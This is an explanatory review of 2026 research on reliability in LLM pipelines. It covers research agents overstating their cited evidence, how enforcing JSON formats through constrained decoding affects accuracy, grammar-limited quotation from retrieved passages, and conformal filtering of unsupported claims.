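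To measure such overstatement, the researchers had one agent collect support for each main conclusion from all the documents a report cited. A second agent looked for contrary evidence and limits. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Scores of 3 or more counted as material overstatements.

At least 22% of conclusions reached that level for every system on every set of questions. On one set, the share was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator confirmed only 62% of the material overstatements the judge flagged in a sample of 73 claims.

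Some reports claimed methods that had each worked alone would work together. Others omitted the conditions under which a result held, or described partial progress as a final solution. In each case, the cited papers supported only part of the conclusion.

The agents usually had not read the papers they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search extracts, which for Luna were typically under 600 characters. They could easily miss a qualification further down the page. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Material overstatements fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

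A model can misdescribe a source even when the source is in its input. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether six systems could determine from relevant papers if a research question had already been studied. Independent checks rejected 26 of the systems' 38 claims that a paper was a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and 3 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model can catch many of its own misreadings if the pipeline has it recheck its claims against the source.

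*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence and show contradictions between sources instead of smoothing them over. That would help readers judge the conflicts an agent has found. But even Singha Roy and colleagues' search for contrary evidence covers only documents that the report cites. Every citation in a report can therefore pass the check even if the agent never found an important study, or never asked the question that would have led to it.

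## Does forcing a fixed format remove errors or hide them?

Pipeline components often pass their results as JSON records. A missing bracket, or a word where a number belongs, can stop the next component from running. Constrained decoding prevents such format errors as the model writes. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether it makes the records' contents more or less accurate, partly because they count different things as errors.

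### Blocking tokens one at a time

A developer writes a schema or grammar, and software compiles it into rules for which token may follow which. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software applies them. After each token, it updates its position in the rules, works out which tokens they allow next, and sets the probability of every other token to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and the system picks the next token from those. This repeats until the record is complete.

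Suppose a model is recording the length of a 30-minute meeting, and the schema requires a whole number. The model gives the bare number 30 a probability of 40%, the bare number 180 a probability of 10%, and a quotation mark the other 50%. After the quotation mark, it would always write 30 as text. The software blocks the quotation mark and divides the other two probabilities by their total, 0.5.

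| What the model writes | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 30 as a number | 40% | 80% |
| 30 in quotation marks | 50% | 0% |
| 180 as a number | 10% | 20% |

The constraint removes every format error and doubles the chance of a right answer in the required format. It also doubles the chance of a correctly formatted record with the wrong meeting length. The probabilities are invented, but *The Constraint Tax* reports this mistake. A small model had to book a 30-minute meeting with someone called Leo. It produced a record that a calendar program would accept, with the right date, time, attendee and topic but a length of 180 minutes.

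### Why the right answer shouldn't become less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the first row of that table can't get worse under certain conditions. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the right answer without the constraint, and let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *t* on the way to that answer. The software divides by *Z*ₜ at every step, so

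probability with the constraint = *P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ).

Every *Z* is at most one, so the division can't lower the probability. The probability rises whenever the constraint blocks something the model might otherwise have written along the way.

The proof assumes that the right answer satisfies the constraint. It also compares only cases with the same prompt, required format and reasoning before the answer. The meeting example shows how the first assumption can fail. A program that accepted numbers in quotation marks would get the right length 90% of the time without the constraint and 80% with it, because the constraint rules out one acceptable way of writing 30.

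Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by marking any answer that breaks the required format as wrong, even if the only fault is a code fence (the marks around a block of code) around a correct record. This rule makes some of their gains look very large. Enforcing JSON raised Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics from 0% to 86.7%, but without enforcement their software could read only 0.2% of the model's records. When the same model reasoned in ordinary text and wrote only its final answer in JSON, enforcement raised its score from 82.9% to 86.7%.

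### Asking for a format and enforcing it

When a fixed format lowers accuracy, it is usually because the format changes the model's reasoning. A model that has to answer in JSON may write out fewer reasoning steps, or none if the schema has no field for them.

Asking for a format in the prompt often changes a model's answers even before the format is enforced. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free-form answers from six open models with answers in JSON and three other formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The formatted answers were usually shorter than the free-form ones, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

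Enforcement alone can also change the reasoning. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points when Lee and colleagues forced it to write in XML, another data format. It often skipped the calculation and wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON caused no such drop, so they suspect the model's training covered only JSON.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) blames format enforcement rather than the prompt. The table gives accuracy on 200 school mathematics questions, averaged over five runs.

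| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Enforcing a format lowered accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, though the middle figure is noisy. Most of the evidence against enforcement therefore comes from the model with the 25.3-point drop. Qwen3-8B is the only model that both studies tested, and in both, enforcement lowered its accuracy by about two points or less. Asking for a format lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points in Lee and colleagues' tests but raised it by 4.2 in Verma's. The tasks were different, and asking for a format may disrupt less reasoning on simpler problems.

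If Verma used the same prompt and marking with and without enforcement, the proof leaves two explanations for Llama's lower score. Either enforcement changed the model's reasoning, or the grammar excluded answers that the marking would have accepted. A developer could find out which by reading a few dozen of the wrong answers.

### Valid records with wrong contents

Small models benefit most from enforced formatting, but they also make the most errors that it can't fix. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. The share of valid records ranged from 79% to 100% across models without enforcement and was 100% for every model with it.

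Some of this improvement was real, because two models had written the prices on a receipt as text and the constraint made them write the correct numbers. But when the task was to search the web and then send an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without the constraint. This incomplete record was valid because the schema allowed a single request.

A stricter schema could have required two requests, but it couldn't have ensured that the email made sense. Another model made both requests, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks under Chavan's scoring because every required field was present.

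*The Constraint Tax* measured how often errors remain after the format is fixed. Three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters answered simple arithmetic, logic and similar questions, first with only a request for JSON and then with a schema that allowed only the answer.

| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
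| Valid record with the right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid record with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program that can read only valid records got about as many right answers with format enforcement as without it. Without enforcement, 38.5% of the outputs failed visibly, so the pipeline could have retried them or passed them to a larger model. Enforcement turned nearly all of these failures into valid records with wrong answers.

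The visible format failures were not a useful warning of wrong answers, because about 38% of the wrong answers were in invalid records, and so were about 39% of the right ones. Enforcing the format did harm here mainly by making the answers worse, rather than by hiding a useful warning.

In the calendar experiment that produced Leo's three-hour meeting, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote valid records for all 200 requests when simply asked for JSON, and 91.5% of them were right. With the schema enforced, 48% were right, and nearly all the errors were wrong meeting lengths.

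This result is hard to reconcile with the proof. If a model already writes valid records every time, a constraint that permits all valid records should hardly change its output. The software may have enforced stricter rules than the schema, such as a fixed order of fields or fixed spacing, or the two runs may have differed in some other way.

Constrained-decoding software varies considerably. Geng and colleagues found that the best of six systems could handle twice as many real schemas as the worst. *The Constraint Tax* found that one model's accuracy depended on which software served it. A developer should therefore compare accuracy with and without enforcement on the system that will run the pipeline.

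### Constraining only the final answer

Models answer more accurately when they finish reasoning before the format constraint applies. In a smaller experiment in *The Constraint Tax*, four models got 26.8% of answers right with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that also had a field for reasoning, and 40.7% when they solved the problem freely and then put the answer into the format. All the records produced by the last method were valid.

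Lee and colleagues got a similar result by having models answer in ordinary text and then reformat the answer in a second call. Compared with writing the format directly, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered it in two. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting a model think in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer helped about as often, but significantly lowered accuracy in 11 combinations.

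A constraint can also correct an answer if the task determines part of the answer's form. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names. For "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", one model correctly listed o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". A rule requiring exactly four letters changed this to "oyaa". Llama 3 8B's score on this task rose from 53.6% to 71.0%. The whole gain came from the length rule, since enforcing JSON alone changed nothing.

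The rule works because the right letters are already in the reasoning. If the model had found only three letters, the same rule would have made it invent a fourth. Factual questions carry the same risk, since a schema that requires a person's birthday doesn't let the model leave it blank.

### Limiting a model to the retrieved sources

A constraint can also limit what a model can cite. If a search returns five passages, the schema can require each claim to carry a passage number from one to five, or the words "not found". The model then can't cite a source that doesn't exist, but it can still pick a passage that doesn't support the claim. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, that fault was much more common than broken links.

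A stricter version lets the model write only words that appear in sequence in a retrieved passage. This guarantees that the quotation is genuine, but because the model chooses one word at a time, it can also make an irrelevant quotation much more likely. Suppose the question is whether anyone died in a drug trial, and the passages contain two sentences, "No deaths occurred" and "The trial enrolled 400 patients". Without this constraint, the model starts with "The" 60% of the time, usually continuing with "passages report no deaths", and completes the enrolment sentence in only 1% of those cases. It starts with "No" the other 40% of the time and completes the right quotation in 90% of those cases. With the constraint, an answer that starts with "The" can only continue as the enrolment sentence, so the model gives the irrelevant quotation 60% of the time.

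Both first words are permitted, so the constraint doesn't affect the first step. Once the model has written "The", however, the only permitted continuation is the sentence about enrolment. The right quotation therefore becomes slightly more likely, as the proof requires, rising from 36% to 40%, but the irrelevant one rises from 0.6% to 60%.

Rescaling the probabilities of whole quotations would avoid this. The model gives the right quotation a probability of 36% and the irrelevant one 0.6%, so sampling would pick the right one about 98% of the time. Lee and colleagues note that exact sampling of this kind is generally impractical, because the software would have to consider every possible continuation, and that existing methods only approximate it. For a short list of candidate quotations, though, a pipeline could score each one in full.

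The "not found" option helps only if the model uses it at the right times. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026; a different Lee) provides some indirect evidence. Three Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten software tools or answer "None". A suitable tool was on the list for half of the 400 requests, and "None" was correct for the other half. Lee ran the test in English and Korean, and compared free answers with answers restricted to the ten names and "None".

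The constraint improved the models' choice of tool in all six cases, by 10 to 63 points. But in English, the share of correct "None" answers fell by 29.5 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 26.5 for the 1.7-billion one and 8.8 for the 4-billion one. In Korean, it fell by 24.5 points for the 1.7-billion model and hardly changed for the other two. The models could always answer "None", but the constraint mostly made them more likely to name a tool.

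The constraint also stops the model after one line, which caused some of the change. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered correct "None" answers by 20 points, and adding the list of names recovered 19.5 of those points. Across all the models, the list turned 698 wrong responses into a correct "None", but 545 of those had contained no readable answer before, so the list mostly repaired unreadable text rather than improving decisions.

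A model choosing between passage numbers and "not found" might likewise cite a passage too readily, though a larger model may not. Developers can test this by including questions that the retrieved passages don't answer.

### Deleting claims to meet a target

A pipeline can let the model write freely, then delete claims from the finished answer until the rest meet a reliability target. Conformal factuality does this with a statistical guarantee. It splits the answer into atomic claims, scores each one by how well the evidence supports it, and keeps only those above a threshold.

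The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of earlier answers with every claim labelled as supported or unsupported. For each answer, the software records the highest score among its unsupported claims. A threshold at that score would remove all the unsupported claims from that answer.

Suppose there are 30 calibration answers and the target is that 90% of filtered answers contain no unsupported claim. The software ranks the 30 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 28th as the threshold. In general, with *n* calibration answers and a permitted failure rate of α, it uses the score in position

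(*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If a new answer comes from the same source as the calibration answers, the highest score among its unsupported claims is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. The threshold removes every unsupported claim if that score is in one of the lowest 28 places, which has a probability of 28/31, or just over 90%. For a target of 95%, the threshold is the highest of the 30 calibration scores. For 99%, the formula requires a 31st calibration score, which doesn't exist, so the software has to delete every claim.

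*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports that a method for filtering claims out of answers met its 95% target with two older models that searched several times before answering. Filtering raised the share of answers with no unsupported claim from between 56% and 76% to between 95.8% and 97.2%. But only 4% to 31% of claims remained, and an answer with no claims left counted as a success.

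A second study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), used GPT-6 Luna, which decided when to search again. The table gives the results at the 95% target on three sets of 60 questions.

| Question set | Questions with any answer left | Claims kept | Remaining answers that are fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
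| TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |

For every 100 Natural Questions, the unfiltered system gave about 65 fully supported answers and 35 with an unsupported claim. The filtered system gave about 15 fully supported answers, two with an unsupported claim, and 83 blanks. The guarantee's 95% target covers blanks too, which is why only 89% of the answers a reader would see were fully supported.

This is partly due to how claims are scored. Rehman and Yeh multiply the passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim. A claim that a free trial lasts 30 days is very similar to a passage saying that it lasts 14. When unsupported claims can score that highly, the threshold has to be high, so it also removes many supported claims.

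Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared other ways of scoring claims. Small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another matched or outperformed large language models asked to rate each claim, using less than a hundredth of the computation. But every method still lost many true claims at strict targets.

The guarantee also depends on the labels. In both of Rehman and Yeh's studies, the model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims. If it systematically labels some kinds of unsupported claims as supported, the threshold will let similar claims through, and these errors won't show up in the measured success rate.

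New answers must also resemble the calibration answers. When Chen and colleagues set a threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims written by Qwen3-4B, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the target rate but left many more answers empty.

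A developer who changes the generator, the search system or the type of question therefore needs a new calibration set. Even when that set matches actual use, the guarantee holds only on average across all questions. A system can meet a 95% target overall by doing very well on easy questions while failing much more often on hard ones, so anyone relying on it for a particular kind of question should calibrate on that kind alone.
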